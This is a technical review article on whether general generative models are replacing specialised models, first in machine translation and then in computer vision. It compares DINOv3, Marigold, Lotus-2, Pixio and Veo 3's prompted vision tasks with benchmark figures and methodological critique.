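The same comparison shows one reason customers might leave a traditional translation service. Companies often supply a glossary of product names and technical terms that a translation must use. On a test of glossary use, Google Translate scored 38.1, against 89.7 for Cohere's translation model and 92.1 for Gemma 4, a general model with 31 billion weights. A general model can use a glossary because it already follows instructions.

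Results for less common languages are mixed. One WMT26 team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate between English and eleven languages of north-eastern India without training a model. For each text, its system searched a collection of existing translations and added similar examples to the prompt. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) reports the best BLEU score on nine of 19 tasks. A study in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation gave systems only 358 sentences from the right subject area. A specialised service that adapts to such examples led overall, but Gemini Pro beat it in six of 14 languages.

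General models have largely displaced the older translation systems, but even the best systems translate poorly into some languages. At WMT25, the best system from English into Maasai averaged 11.5 out of 100, and a human translation from English into Icelandic beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 points.

### Classifiers and other small models

Text classification changed less than translation. Bucher and Martini (2024) found that small fine-tuned models significantly outperformed generative models prompted without examples, including GPT-4, on tasks such as detecting sentiment and political positions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned models like BERT often beat large language models across six difficult datasets. The fine-tuned models did best where the answer depended on patterns in the wording, while large language models did best where it required deeper understanding or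 knowledge of the world. Both studies predate the current models, so their exact margins are out of date.

A newer comparison, reported in *Hy-MT3*, favours prompting. Researchers have long trained small networks to predict how people would rate a translation, and the WMT26 organisers tested such networks against prompted language models. Agreement with human judges, averaged over two measures with a maximum of 1, was 0.83 for a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.74 for COMET22, a fine-tuned BERT-type network, even though only COMET22 had a human translation to compare with. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET22 that works without a human translation, reached 0.58.

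The trained metrics also make errors that a reader would notice at once. In one case from *In the Blind*, one model was asked to translate a film dialogue into Kazakh but produced fluent Russian, and all three trained metrics gave its output the highest score. A language identifier, a small program that only recognises which language a text is in, labelled the output as Russian with full confidence, and the researchers' selection rule then rejected it.

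Such narrow tools are still common. The WMT25 organisers used a small network to pick out texts that would be hard to translate, another model to transcribe speech, and a language identifier to check the results. They also ran a trained quality metric over all the parallel text they offered teams as training data. These jobs are simple or involve so much text that a large model would cost too much.

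When developers need a small translation model, they now tend to make it from a general one. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido et al., 2026) describes a competition in which one track required teams to shrink Gemma 3, a general model with 12 billion weights, to meet memory and speed requirements.

### The argument for vision

Wiedemer and colleagues apply the language precedent to vision. Their argument has four premises:

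1. In language processing, large models trained to generate web text replaced most task-specific models, and prompting replaced training for each task.
2. Vision today resembles language processing a few years ago, with excellent specialised models but no model that can solve any problem from a prompt alone.
3. Video generators have the same ingredients as language models, namely large-scale training on web data with the aim of generating it.
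4. Veo 3 already does many tasks without training for them. It is less accurate than specialised models, but so was GPT-3, and it improved greatly on Veo 2 within about half a year.

They conclude that video models will become for vision what language models are for text. The September 2025 abstract says Veo's abilities indicate that video models "are" on this path, while the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, uses the slightly more cautious "may be".

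This analogy is only as good as the similarity between the two fields in the respects that mattered. The first premise is broadly true of translation, but prompting was not the only cause. GPT-3 scored lower than fine-tuned models on most of the tests above, and general models became widely useful after instruction tuning and training on human preferences. Wiedemer and colleagues accept this, and compare Veo 3 to a language model before those stages. The precedent therefore supports an instruction-tuned generator such as Vision Banana better than it supports prompt-only use.

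The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. GPT-3 shows that a general model can start out worse than task-specific models and still succeed. But people remember GPT-3 as a precedent because its successors did well, so it does not show how often this happens.

Some researchers also reject the third premise. The Decoder's *Deepmind says video models for visual tasks could become what LLMs are* reports that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, sees generating video as a dead end for modeling the world. He prefers models such as V-JEPA 2, which learn from video by predicting abstract features of the missing parts rather than their pixels. If he is right, a general vision model may still emerge, but from non-generative pretraining.

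### Where language had an advantage

Text tasks shared a format before anyone built a general model. Summaries, translations and categories such as "positive" are all text, so T5 only had to put a label naming the task in front of the input. Vision tasks produce boxes, masks and distances, which an image generator has to express in colours. If grey values from 0 to 255 represent distances from 0 to 80 metres, each step is about 31 centimetres, so rounding alone can change a distance of 1 metre by up to 16%. Researchers can design a finer code, but the generator then has to learn it, whereas a language model can write "1.16 metres" using digits it has seen many times.

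Web text also contains worked examples of many language tasks, such as summaries under articles and answers under questions. Radford and colleagues had tried to remove pages in other languages from GPT-2's training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. Yet GPT-2 reached a BLEU score of 11.5 from French into English. The translations were poor, but the researchers identified a likely source for the ability in English pages that quoted a French phrase and then explained it.

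Photographs rarely come with masks or depth maps. Most masks exist because researchers paid for them, as they did for Cityscapes. *3D & The Bitter Lesson*, a researcher's blog post on a 2025 vision conference, similarly argues that no application gets three-dimensional data for free on a large scale. Green-screen footage is a partial exception because it shows objects against a plain colour. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that such footage may be why Veo 3 segments objects better when the prompt asks for a green background.

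The shortage matters most for prompt-only use, because developers can add the missing examples in later training. Rogers argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) that developers can generate more question-answer pairs to teach a language model the format, but that the facts in them must keep coming from people. Vision has an advantage for depth, because computer-rendered scenes like those used for Depth Anything 3 and Vision Banana provide the correct distances without anyone having to measure them, though these scenes may differ from real ones.

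### Whether vision tasks will disappear

Part-of-speech tagging and parsing suggest that specialised models can also lose their place when their task is rarely needed. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about the Veo 3 paper, lists tagging with translation and summarization as jobs that large language models can now do, but few people ask them to tag text. Tagging and parsing were mostly steps towards something else, and a model that goes straight from a question to its answer does not need them. Some software still uses taggers and similar tools. The WMT25 organisers, for example, used one program to split Japanese text into words and another to find sentence boundaries, so that they could count the words and sentences in their test set.

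Vincent Sitzmann, who leads the Scene Representation Group at MIT, expects the same to happen in vision. He writes in *The Bitter Lesson of Computer Vision* that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". In his view, masks and 3D reconstructions are intermediate steps that researchers chose because they could solve them. A robot needs to act, and a network that learns to turn camera images directly into movements can find its own intermediate steps. According to the blog post *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, he counts even camera positions among the steps researchers chose, although most 3D vision depends on them.

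In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that building human ideas about thinking into AI systems fails in the long run, and that methods that make use of more computation win. His examples include computer vision, where early researchers designed programs to search for edges and simple shapes, but later neural networks used neither.

*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from Brown University's IVL laboratory, accepts that many vision tasks may turn out to be unnecessary, but points to uses that involve no robot. Engineers measure parts with cameras, artists build scenes for virtual reality, and biologists analyse animal behaviour. Here the measurement or the 3D scene is the final product. On this view, a depth map is more like a translation than a parse tree, at least when someone wants the distances themselves.

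The reply also disputes that 3D structure is a human invention like a grammar. Objects have positions and shapes whether or not a researcher chooses to represent them, and hospitals already treat CT scans as raw data. According to the reply, models may also learn more per example from 3D data. Video generators train on millions of hours of footage, whereas DUSt3R and VGGT, two models that reconstruct scenes from photographs, used only 8 to 20 million pairs of images and 3D points. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of 3D data because, as the reply notes, both models also benefited from earlier training on ordinary images.

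## One pretrained network behind many tasks: DINOv3 and Marigold

Like language processing with BERT, computer vision has networks that one team pretrains and others reuse by adding a head or fine-tuning a copy for each task. SAM 3 and Depth Anything 3 both start from such a network. Researchers still disagree about the best way to pretrain one. If learning to produce images teaches a network more about scenes than other methods do, image generators have an advantage in taking over vision tasks. Meta's DINOv3 is a leading example of non-generative pretraining, while Marigold and its successors start from image generators.

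### How DINOv3 learns without labels

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion weights on about 1.7 billion images, most of them from public Instagram posts. The training uses no labels and doesn't involve generating images. It uses two versions of the network, a student and a teacher, and takes two large and eight small crops from each photograph. The student is trained to produce the same output for a small crop, such as a dog's ear, as the teacher produces for a large crop showing the whole dog. A second loss trains the student to match the teacher's features for patches that are hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves as the student does.

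The student could match the teacher perfectly if both gave the same output for every image. To prevent this, training spreads the outputs evenly over many possible values, and an additional loss term pushes the features of different images apart.

Long training caused another problem. Classification kept improving, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 of the million training steps. The features of each patch had become more like the summary of the whole image, so a patch could closely resemble unrelated patches elsewhere in the picture. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with a loss they call Gram anchoring. Let X be a table with one row of features per patch, each row scaled to length one. The product X·Xᵀ then contains the similarity of every pair of patches, and the loss is

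L = ‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

where S is the student and G an earlier version of the network, from before the features deteriorated. If two patches on a bus had a similarity of 0.9 in the earlier version, and a bus patch and a road patch 0.2, the loss penalises the student for departing from either value. The features themselves can still change. With the best version of this loss, mIoU on ADE20K rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, hardly moved (88.2% to 88.0%).

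The method may not work equally well in networks of different sizes. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant that starts from an older DINO model. In a medium-sized network, the variant made it much easier to match the same point across two views. In a larger network, it had no consistent effect on matching but made it easier to recover an image's appearance from the deeper layers.

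### One frozen network, several heads

Siméoni and colleagues froze DINOv3 for most of their tests and trained only a head for each task. On Cityscapes, a head with a single linear layer, trained on the benchmark's own images, reached an mIoU of 81.1, about three points below SegMan-L, which was also trained on those images. Captions may name an object but don't identify its pixels, and networks pretrained to match pictures with captions did much worse in the same test, at 64.8 for SigLIP 2 and 61.1 for Perception Encoder.

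With larger heads, the frozen network matched fully fine-tuned systems. DINOv3 with a detection head of 100 million weights reached a box AP of 66.1 on COCO, against 66.0 for the best rival, which had about 2 billion trained weights. DINOv3 had a larger lead, 66.4 to 64.0, on a test with the same classes but six kinds of distribution shift. On ADE20K, it tied with the best earlier system at 63.0.

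DINOv3's COCO score is almost nine points above that of the largest YOLO26, but the system has more than 100 times as many weights. The heads can also be large, and the one for ADE20K has 927 million weights, more than the whole of SAM 3. Sharing a network saves computation when a user needs several outputs for the same image, because the frozen network runs once and all the heads use its features. Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller networks to imitate the large one, and one with 840 million weights performed nearly as well.

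### Why early generative pretraining lagged

OpenAI's image GPT (2020) applied GPT-2's training method to images. It treated an image as a sequence of pixels and learned to predict each pixel from the ones before it. These sequences quickly become very long, so the researchers had to shrink the images heavily, which removes much of the detail that segmentation and depth estimation need.

Masked autoencoders (MAE), introduced a year later, were closer to BERT. An MAE hides about 75% of an image's patches, passes the rest through an encoder, and uses a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels. Users keep only the encoder after training. MAEs became popular as a starting point for fine-tuning, but their frozen features were weak. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li et al., 2025) reports an mIoU of 35.2 on ADE20K for a frozen MAE with a linear head, compared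 with 47.4 for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2 had half as many weights but had trained on far more images.

Yang and colleagues identify three faults in the MAE design besides its small training set. First, the best features came from the middle of the encoder, around block 20 of 32. They suggest that the decoder was too weak to reconstruct the missing pixels alone, so the later encoder blocks learned to help reconstruct them instead of describing the scene. Second, MAE hid patches individually, which often left a visible patch right beside a hidden one. The network could then fill the gap by copying the neighbouring colours, without recognising anything. Third, MAE summarised the whole image in a single vector, which they consider too little for properties as different as the type of scene, the objects in it and the camera's position.

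The Large Vision Model of Bai and colleagues (2024) returned to predicting sequences, but of whole images. Its training data included photographs paired with their masks or depth maps. A user could show the model a few such pairs, then a new photograph, and it would generate the missing mask or depth map. This resembles prompting more than sharing features across tasks, although the model had trained on labelled examples of the tasks.

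### The objection to predicting pixels

Yann LeCun and his colleagues think generative pretraining is weak because of its goal, not just because of how particular networks are designed. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, gives the example of a field of grass. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every blade, which rarely matters and can't be known from the visible part of the picture. This uses training effort that could go towards predictable things, such as the path of a moving object.

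V-JEPA 2 therefore predicts features. Let x be the visible part of a video clip, y the full clip and m the positions of the hidden patches. An encoder E and a predictor P learn to minimise, over the hidden patches,

L = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

where Ē is a slowly moving average of the encoder. If the encoder leaves the position of each blade of grass out of its features, the predictor no longer has to guess it. As in DINOv3, a network could cheat by producing the same features for everything, and the slow-moving copy, which the loss does not adjust directly, helps to prevent this.

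Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. With a small added classifier, the model raised the best score for forecasting a person's next action in kitchen videos by 44%, to 39.7. In tests by Siméoni and colleagues, frozen V-JEPA 2 features classified 73.8% of clips correctly on a benchmark that depends on motion, against 70.1% for DINOv3. On Kinetics-400, where the objects in view often reveal the activity, DINOv3 led by 87.8% to 83.3%. These results show that predicting features works for video, but they don't measure how much it helps compared with predicting pixels, because no version of V-JEPA 2 trained to predict pixels was tested.

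*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) tests the objection more directly. It separates images into components that account for most of the variation in their pixels and components that account for little. The first kind matter most for reconstructing a picture, but the second kind were more useful for recognising what it shows. An autoencoder learned the first kind early and the second kind last, and only if training went on long enough. The complaint about grass was that a pixel loss can reward the wrong details. It also gives useful details a low priority, since the colour of a large sky affects far more pixels than the shape of a cat's ear. The paper suggests changing how images are corrupted during training, so pixel predictors could still improve.

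### A stronger pixel predictor

Yang and colleagues, also at Meta, built one called Pixio. It keeps the MAE method but hides patches in 4 × 4 groups, so that copying from neighbours is less useful. Its decoder has 32 blocks instead of 8, and eight vectors summarise each image instead of one. They trained it on 2 billion web images, in which hard-to-reconstruct images appear more often.

The researchers trained an original MAE and a smaller-mask version of Pixio on the same 2 billion images to separate the effects of design and data. Pixio's mIoU on ADE20K was 46.8, compared with 37.2 for the MAE, and its accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures by their nearest neighbours was 59.5%, compared with 37.9%. Much of the earlier weakness therefore came from MAE's design, not from using pixels as the target.

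The main comparison is between a Pixio encoder with 631 million weights and a DINOv3 encoder with 841 million:

| Test | Measure | Pixio | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric depth in rooms (NYUv2), frozen encoder | Root-mean-square error in metres, lower is better | 0.268 | 0.320 |
| Segmentation (ADE20K), frozen encoder and linear head | mIoU | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| 3D reconstruction from two photographs (ScanNet++) | Relative depth error, lower is better | 4.2% | 5.1% |
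| Relative depth on the road (KITTI), encoder fine-tuned | AbsRel, lower is better | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Robot control, four benchmarks | Average score | 78.4 | 75.3 |

Pixio is better than DINOv3 on most of the geometric tests and about equal on segmentation, but much worse at classification without fine-tuning. The largest Pixio model classified 68.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly by nearest neighbours, while DINOv3 reached 84.6% even after a shortened training run. Yang and colleagues point out that ImageNet pictures made up 10% of DINOv3's training, while they did not deliberately include any in Pixio's. This probably explains at least part of the gap.

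The two encoders had similar but not equal resources. Each learned from a larger teacher, with 5.4 billion weights for Pixio and 6.7 billion for DINOv3. Pixio's teacher processed about 20 billion images, counting repeats. DINOv3's main training run processed about 4 billion, at 4,096 per step for a million steps, but used ten crops of each. The result weakens the claim that predicting pixels cannot produce good features. It is weaker evidence about image generators, because an MAE learns to fill gaps in an image, not to create a realistic picture from a description.

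### Turning an image generator into a depth estimator

*Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) introduced Marigold, which is built on the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, its latent code. During training, the system adds random noise to this code, and a network called a U-Net learns to remove it. To create a new picture, the U-Net starts from a code of pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the user's text. A decoder then turns the code into pixels.

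Marigold adapts Stable Diffusion to produce a depth map from a photograph instead of a picture from text. *Marigold* (2025) explains that the original autoencoder can compress both the photograph and the depth map, since a depth map can be stored as a grey picture. The developers add noise to the compressed depth map, join it to the compressed photograph, and fine-tune the U-Net to recover the clean version with the photograph as a guide. They leave the rest of Stable Diffusion unchanged. For a new photograph, the trained model starts with noise in place of the compressed depth map and produces relative depth.

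The fine-tuning used only 74,000 computer-rendered images of rooms and streets. The 2023 paper attributes the success to what Stable Diffusion had learned about scenes in its original training. A comparison with Depth Anything V2, which builds on DINOv2, partly supports this explanation. One version of that model was trained on 54,000 images, a similar amount of depth data. *Marigold V2* (Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues, 2026) lists the errors of both models. Marigold's error was about half as large on ETH3D, a mixed set of indoor and outdoor scenes (6.5% against 12.3%). Depth Anything V2 had lower errors on the other three test sets they have in common, though on one of them the difference was only 5.4% against 5.5%. A network that had never learned to generate images therefore also needed little depth data.

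### What Lotus-2 changed

Because Marigold starts from random noise, it can give a different depth map each time it processes the same photograph. This is a problem because a measurement should have one answer. Averaging several runs reduces the variation, but it also blends shapes that contradict each other.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lotus-2*, removed this randomness. They started from FLUX, a newer image generator, and fine-tuned it on 59,000 rendered images. The table gives the AbsRel after each change, in per cent:

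| Version | NYUv2 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from noise and takes many steps | 8.3 | 13.2 |
| Starts from the photograph's code instead | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Takes one step | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Predicts the depth code directly | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Smooths the joins between patches | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Adds a sharpening stage | 4.1 | 6.7 |

The fourth row needs explaining. FLUX normally predicts a difference between two codes. If z is the photograph's code and f is the network, the depth code would be z − f(z). The network would then have to reproduce all the photograph's texture and colour just so they could be subtracted, and any mistake would leave traces of wallpaper or shadows in the depth map. In Lotus-2, the depth code is f(z). The optional sharpening stage then takes up to ten steps to restore fine edges, though this barely changes the usual depth scores.

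The table makes the changes look somewhat more important than they were. The first version in the table uses Marigold's approach with a newer generator, but its error on NYUv2 is 8.3%, compared with 5.5% for Marigold itself. Lotus-2 reduces the error to 4.1%, a smaller improvement over Marigold than over that first version.

The Lotus-2 paper concludes that a generator's pretrained weights are useful but its generation process is not. In its basic form, Lotus-2 is an ordinary depth network that gives one answer in one pass. It needs separate fine-tuning for depth and for surface normals, whereas Vision Banana, which has since outperformed it, uses the same weights for all its tasks. Di and colleagues therefore classify Marigold and Lotus-2 as specialists.

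### Generators against DINOv3

Siméoni and colleagues also trained a depth head on frozen DINOv3 features, using rendered images. They tested it on the same five datasets as He and colleagues, and the two papers report nearly identical scores for Marigold, which suggests that they scored relative depth in the same way. Each cell below gives AbsRel and then δ1, both in per cent:

| Dataset | Marigold | Lotus-2 | DINOv3 with depth head |
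|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | 5.5 / 96.4 | 4.1 / 97.6 | 4.3 / 98.0 |
| KITTI | 9.9 / 91.6 | 6.7 / 94.5 | 7.3 / 96.7 |
| ETH3D | 6.5 / 95.9 | 4.6 / 98.1 | 5.4 / 97.5 |
| ScanNet | 6.4 / 95.2 | 4.2 / 97.6 | 4.4 / 98.1 |
| DIODE | 30.8 / 77.3 | 22.1 / 75.2 | 25.6 / 82.2 |

Lotus-2 has the lower average error on all five datasets, but DINOv3 predicts more pixels to within 25% of the true depth on four of them. Neither is clearly better, even though Lotus-2's network was adapted to depth and DINOv3's stayed frozen.

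Newer generators have improved the results further. Pavlovic and colleagues built Marigold V2 from Qwen-Image-Edit, an open image editor, in less than a week on a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. Like Lotus-2, it needs only one step. In their tests, its AbsRel was lower than that of Lotus-2 on all five datasets, for example 5.4% against 6.7% on KITTI and 5.2% against 6.5% on DIODE. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above. Lotus-2 had an error of 22.1% on DIODE when He and colleagues tested it, rather than 6.5%, so most of the difference between 22.1% and Marigold V2's 5.2% does not come from the model. A likely reason is that Pavlovic and colleagues fitted the scale and shift with a method that is less sensitive to outliers.

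Pavlovic and colleagues also applied their training method to three generators. Averaged over the five datasets, the error was 7.1% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 4.8% with FLUX.2 klein and 4.1% with Qwen-Image-Edit. They stress that the method works with all three, but the error evidently depends a great deal on the generator. This is encouraging for the idea that progress in image generation will carry over to vision, although the three models differ in size and design as well as in picture quality.

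Marigold V2 also uses DINOv3, a non-generative network, to train its generator. An extra loss makes the generator's internal features resemble those that DINOv3 computes from the true depth map. This mainly helped the generator learn faster. After 30,000 training steps, the error on KITTI was 6.7% with the loss and 7.8% without it. After 160,000 steps, it was 5.3% in both cases, though the researchers still found fine structures clearer with the loss.

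### Comparisons with equal data

None of these experiments shows which kind of pretraining is better. A decisive test would require training an image generator and a network like DINOv3 on the same images, with the same number of weights and the same amount of computation, and giving both the same heads. The comparison between Pixio and DINOv3 comes fairly close to equal conditions, but Pixio is not an image generator. Lotus-2 is built on one, but its pretraining differed from DINOv3's in almost every respect.

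Two other studies are more tightly controlled but narrower in scope. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) trained three kinds of image encoder on the same 2 billion image-text samples. SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, whereas OpenVision 2 and the paper's own method, GenLIP, learned to generate text from pictures. With the encoders frozen, GenLIP did best on most tests of reading documents and answering questions about images, but it was 6.3 points behind OpenVision 2 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures. Generating text was therefore the better training goal for most of these tests, but none of them required the models to produce masks or distances.

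*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares ordinary and generative classifiers trained from random weights. An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes, so it may rely on a shortcut, such as a background that happens to appear with one of them. A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like and picks the class under which a new image is most probable, so it has to account for the rest of the picture too. The generative classifiers were more robust when the shortcut stopped working. Fine-tuning an ordinary classifier pretrained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet pictures improved its accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, but did not significantly close the gap in robustness.

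## A video generator given only prompts: Veo 3

DINOv3 and Marigold both need some training for each new task, even if only of a small head. In a study published in September 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind skipped this training. They gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then looked for the answer in the video it produced.

Veo 3 takes an input picture as the first frame and generates an eight-second video at 24 frames a second (192 frames). For segmentation, the prompt describes an animation in which the background of a photograph fades to green and each object in turn takes on a flat colour. A readout program then converts the colours of one frame into masks.

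The study covers 18,384 videos. Of these, 744 come from 62 tasks that Veo 3 attempted 12 times each, and the researchers judged these by eye. The other 17,640 come from seven tasks with measured scores and are split almost evenly between Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. About three quarters of these 17,640 are attempts at puzzles such as mazes and analogies, and 3,000 are attempts at edge detection or segmentation.

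### Tasks judged by eye

Veo 3 had 12 attempts at each task. It sharpened a blurred picture and removed noise every time, brightened a dark photograph and traced edges 11 times, and marked a described point, the tip of a branch, 7 times. It segmented a photograph correctly 4 times and coloured a black-and-white picture once.

Most of the high rates are for restoring photographs, where the right answer is a natural-looking picture. A video generator learns to produce something close to that, and this type of model is usually trained to remove noise. Edge detection is an exception because it also has a high rate, but an outline drawing doesn't look like a photograph.

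Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo 3 can do a task, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it can do it reliably. Twelve attempts at one picture are weak evidence of reliability. With 4 successes in 12, the true rate for that picture could plausibly be from 10% to 65%, and other pictures may be easier or harder.

Veo 3 failed at estimating depth and surface normals, among other tasks. The depth prompt specified lighter colours for near surfaces and darker ones for far surfaces, and the picture included the colour scale to use. Veo 3 could do little more than separate foreground from background. For surface normals, it coloured two cubes inconsistently and did not blend the colours correctly on a slope. Fine-tuned image generators such as Marigold and Lotus-2 already did at least one of these standard vision tasks well.

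### Edges, objects and animals

The edge-detection test used 50 photographs from BIPEDv2, a dataset in which people have traced the edges. The prompt told Veo 3 to turn all edges into black outlines and let everything else fade to white. Software thinned the outlines and counted an edge pixel as correct if it lay within about 11 pixels of a matching one in the labels. The score for each picture is

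F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of drawn edge pixels that are correct and R the share of labelled edge pixels that Veo 3 found. Taking the best of ten videos for each picture, Veo 3 scored 0.77. The best task-specific model scored 0.90.

Part of this gap comes from the labels. Veo 3 often outlined leaves and the profiles of tyres, which the annotators had skipped. If a model finds all 1,000 labelled edge pixels in a picture and adds 500 real ones that nobody labelled, its precision is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.80. A model trained for the task can learn which edges annotators usually leave out. But Veo 3 also made errors that the labels do not explain, such as missing cracks in a road and the lettering on a car.

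For segmentation, Wiedemer and colleagues chose 50 photographs with one to three objects, each covering at least 5,000 pixels (about 71 by 71). The readout measures how the hue of each pixel changed between the photograph and the video frame. It takes the most common changes as the mask colours and assigns every pixel to the nearest one, so two objects painted in similar colours would merge.

Veo 3 reached a mean IoU of 0.74, again taking the best of ten videos and the best frame in them. Google's image generator Nano Banana scored 0.73, and the specialised model SAM 2 did better than both. The test was also lenient. Its scoring paired each true mask with the predicted mask that overlapped it most and did not penalise extra masks, whereas the scores used for SAM 3 and YOLO26 do. Veo 3 also did not have to name the objects or find a particular one.

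The third test used 54 pictures generated by Nano Banana, each showing one to nine animals that did not overlap. Veo 3 was prompted to turn the background white and line up all the animals in a row, and a program then counted the separate shapes in the last frame. Veo 3 produced the right number at least once in ten attempts for up to 93% of the pictures, while Veo 2 did about as well as guessing.

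Guessing does surprisingly well on this test. A random number from one to nine is right 11% of the time, but the chance of at least one correct guess in ten is

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

so the figure to compare with 93% is 69%. If all pictures were equally hard, Veo 3 would need to succeed in only 23% of single attempts to reach 93% over ten. The pictures probably varied in difficulty, which would make its true single-attempt rate higher than that. The program also checked only the number of shapes, so a video with the right number of altered animals would pass.

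In 5 × 5 mazes, Veo 3 found a legal path within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones. In the analogy test, Veo 3 had to apply a change shown on one object to another, and a language model compared the result with three possible answers. Veo 3 often got changes of colour and size right, but it scored below the 33% expected from guessing on reflections and rotations because it tended to flip or turn the object about the wrong axis. A majority vote over ten attempts lowered both of these scores further.

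### Choosing the best of ten

Most of the scores above depend on a choice that an ordinary user could not make. If sᵢⱼ is the score of attempt j on picture i, the best-of-k score over N pictures is

score@k = (1/N) Σᵢ max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ)

Finding the maximum score requires knowing the correct answer. When the experimenters also choose the best frame, they select from as many as 1,920 frames per picture. Wiedemer and colleagues call the best-frame score a ceiling on performance, and they also report scores for the last frame, which can be picked without knowing the answer. Last-frame scores may understate Veo 3's performance, because the model tends to keep animating a scene after completing the task.

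For some tasks, a program can pick out a correct attempt without knowing the answer in advance. It can check whether a path through a maze crosses a wall, so ten attempts and a checker would make a usable maze solver. Checking whether a mask follows the outline of a dog is much harder, and a program that could do it reliably would already have to do most of what a segmentation model does. Best-of-ten scores are therefore more informative for maze solving than for perception tasks.

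Wiedemer and colleagues note that scores were still rising at ten attempts, and they expect more attempts and automatic checking to improve performance. Part of this rise comes from scoring only the best attempt, since an extra attempt can never lower that score. Di and colleagues avoided this effect in their later test of prompted image generators by allowing one attempt per image.

To find the right frame without knowing the answer, Wiedemer and colleagues suggest asking for a glowing red dot to appear when the task is complete. They also found it useful to give Veo 3 something harmless to animate, such as a spinning colour wheel, so that the rest of the picture stays still.

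### How much depends on the prompt

Changing the background in the segmentation prompt from white to green raised the score from 0.66 to 0.74. The researchers compared the two colours on the same 50 pictures they used to report the score, so the higher figure partly reflects choosing the better prompt after seeing the results.

The effect was much larger in a test of symmetry, where Veo 3 had to mirror a coloured pattern onto the empty half of a grid. Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten prompts on 25 recognisable shapes and 25 random patterns, with one attempt at each. Depending on the prompt, Veo 3 succeeded on 8% to 48% of the shapes and 4% to 68% of the random patterns. The best prompt named the axis of reflection and told Veo 3 to leave the existing pattern alone. One of the worst asked for a smooth, realistic animation that completed the pattern, though a person would probably have understood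 that prompt just as well.

Google's service passes each prompt to a language model, which may rewrite it before it reaches the video generator. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles in their study, and they treated the two models as a single system. To check whether a language model alone could solve other tasks, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the starting pictures for the mazes, the symmetry test and a robot-navigation task. It could not solve them reliably. They did not report a similar check for edge detection or segmentation, but a rewritten prompt cannot supply the exact outline of an object.

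Wiedemer and colleagues answer such concerns by distinguishing performance from ability. A maze can be presented as a black-and-white grid, a video game or a photograph of a garden, and the solution can be shown as a line or a moving figure. Veo 3 might fail on one version but solve another, so they regard its scores as a lower bound on its ability.

This is a fair point about prompts, but it does not apply to the selection of videos and frames. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on newer generators, describes best-of-N selection with the correct answer as an upper bound that no automatic checker can exceed. The segmentation score of 0.74 is therefore higher than a user would get with the same prompt and no answer key, though a better prompt might raise the user's score above it. Whether Veo 3 can replace a model such as SAM 3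 depends on the score the user actually gets.

### Small objects and moving cameras

Guo, Chen and colleagues soon tested Veo 3 on harder pictures in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025). They generated six videos for each prompt and rated them good, moderate or bad. In one group of tests, Veo 3 had to focus on a particular object and show its colour or position clearly. It did well with a prominent handbag, but sometimes missed a motorcycle that was small or surrounded by other things. It could not find a tiny, indistinct object even when the prompt described where to look. In another group, it had trouble understanding depth, which agrees with the failures Wiedemer and colleagues had found.

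These results come from a few hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common the errors are. They suggest that the segmentation test was easy partly because its objects were large. Guo and colleagues also found that most video models could not reliably keep the camera still, and they relaxed their ratings to allow for this. In a measurement task, even slight camera movement can put an otherwise good mask in the wrong place. The researchers concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" when used alone for visual reasoning.

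### Tracking a point with a red dot

In *Point Prompting*, Shrivastava, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that video generators are better suited to point tracking, which means following one spot on a surface, such as a mark on a dog's ear, through a video. They painted a red dot on that spot in the first frame, added noise to the video, and had the open video generator Wan2.1 restore it. If the generator treats the dot as part of the dog, the dot moves with the ear, and a simple program can find it by its colour.

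To make the method work, the researchers first reduce the red in the original video so that the program cannot mistake another object for the dot. They also steer each generation step away from what Wan2.1 would produce without the dot, because the generator otherwise tends to remove the dot. Finally, they repeat the process but let the generator change only the area around the dot, which corrects small shifts in the picture. The method leaves the weights unchanged but requires access to the generation process, which users of a closed service like Veo 3 usually lack.

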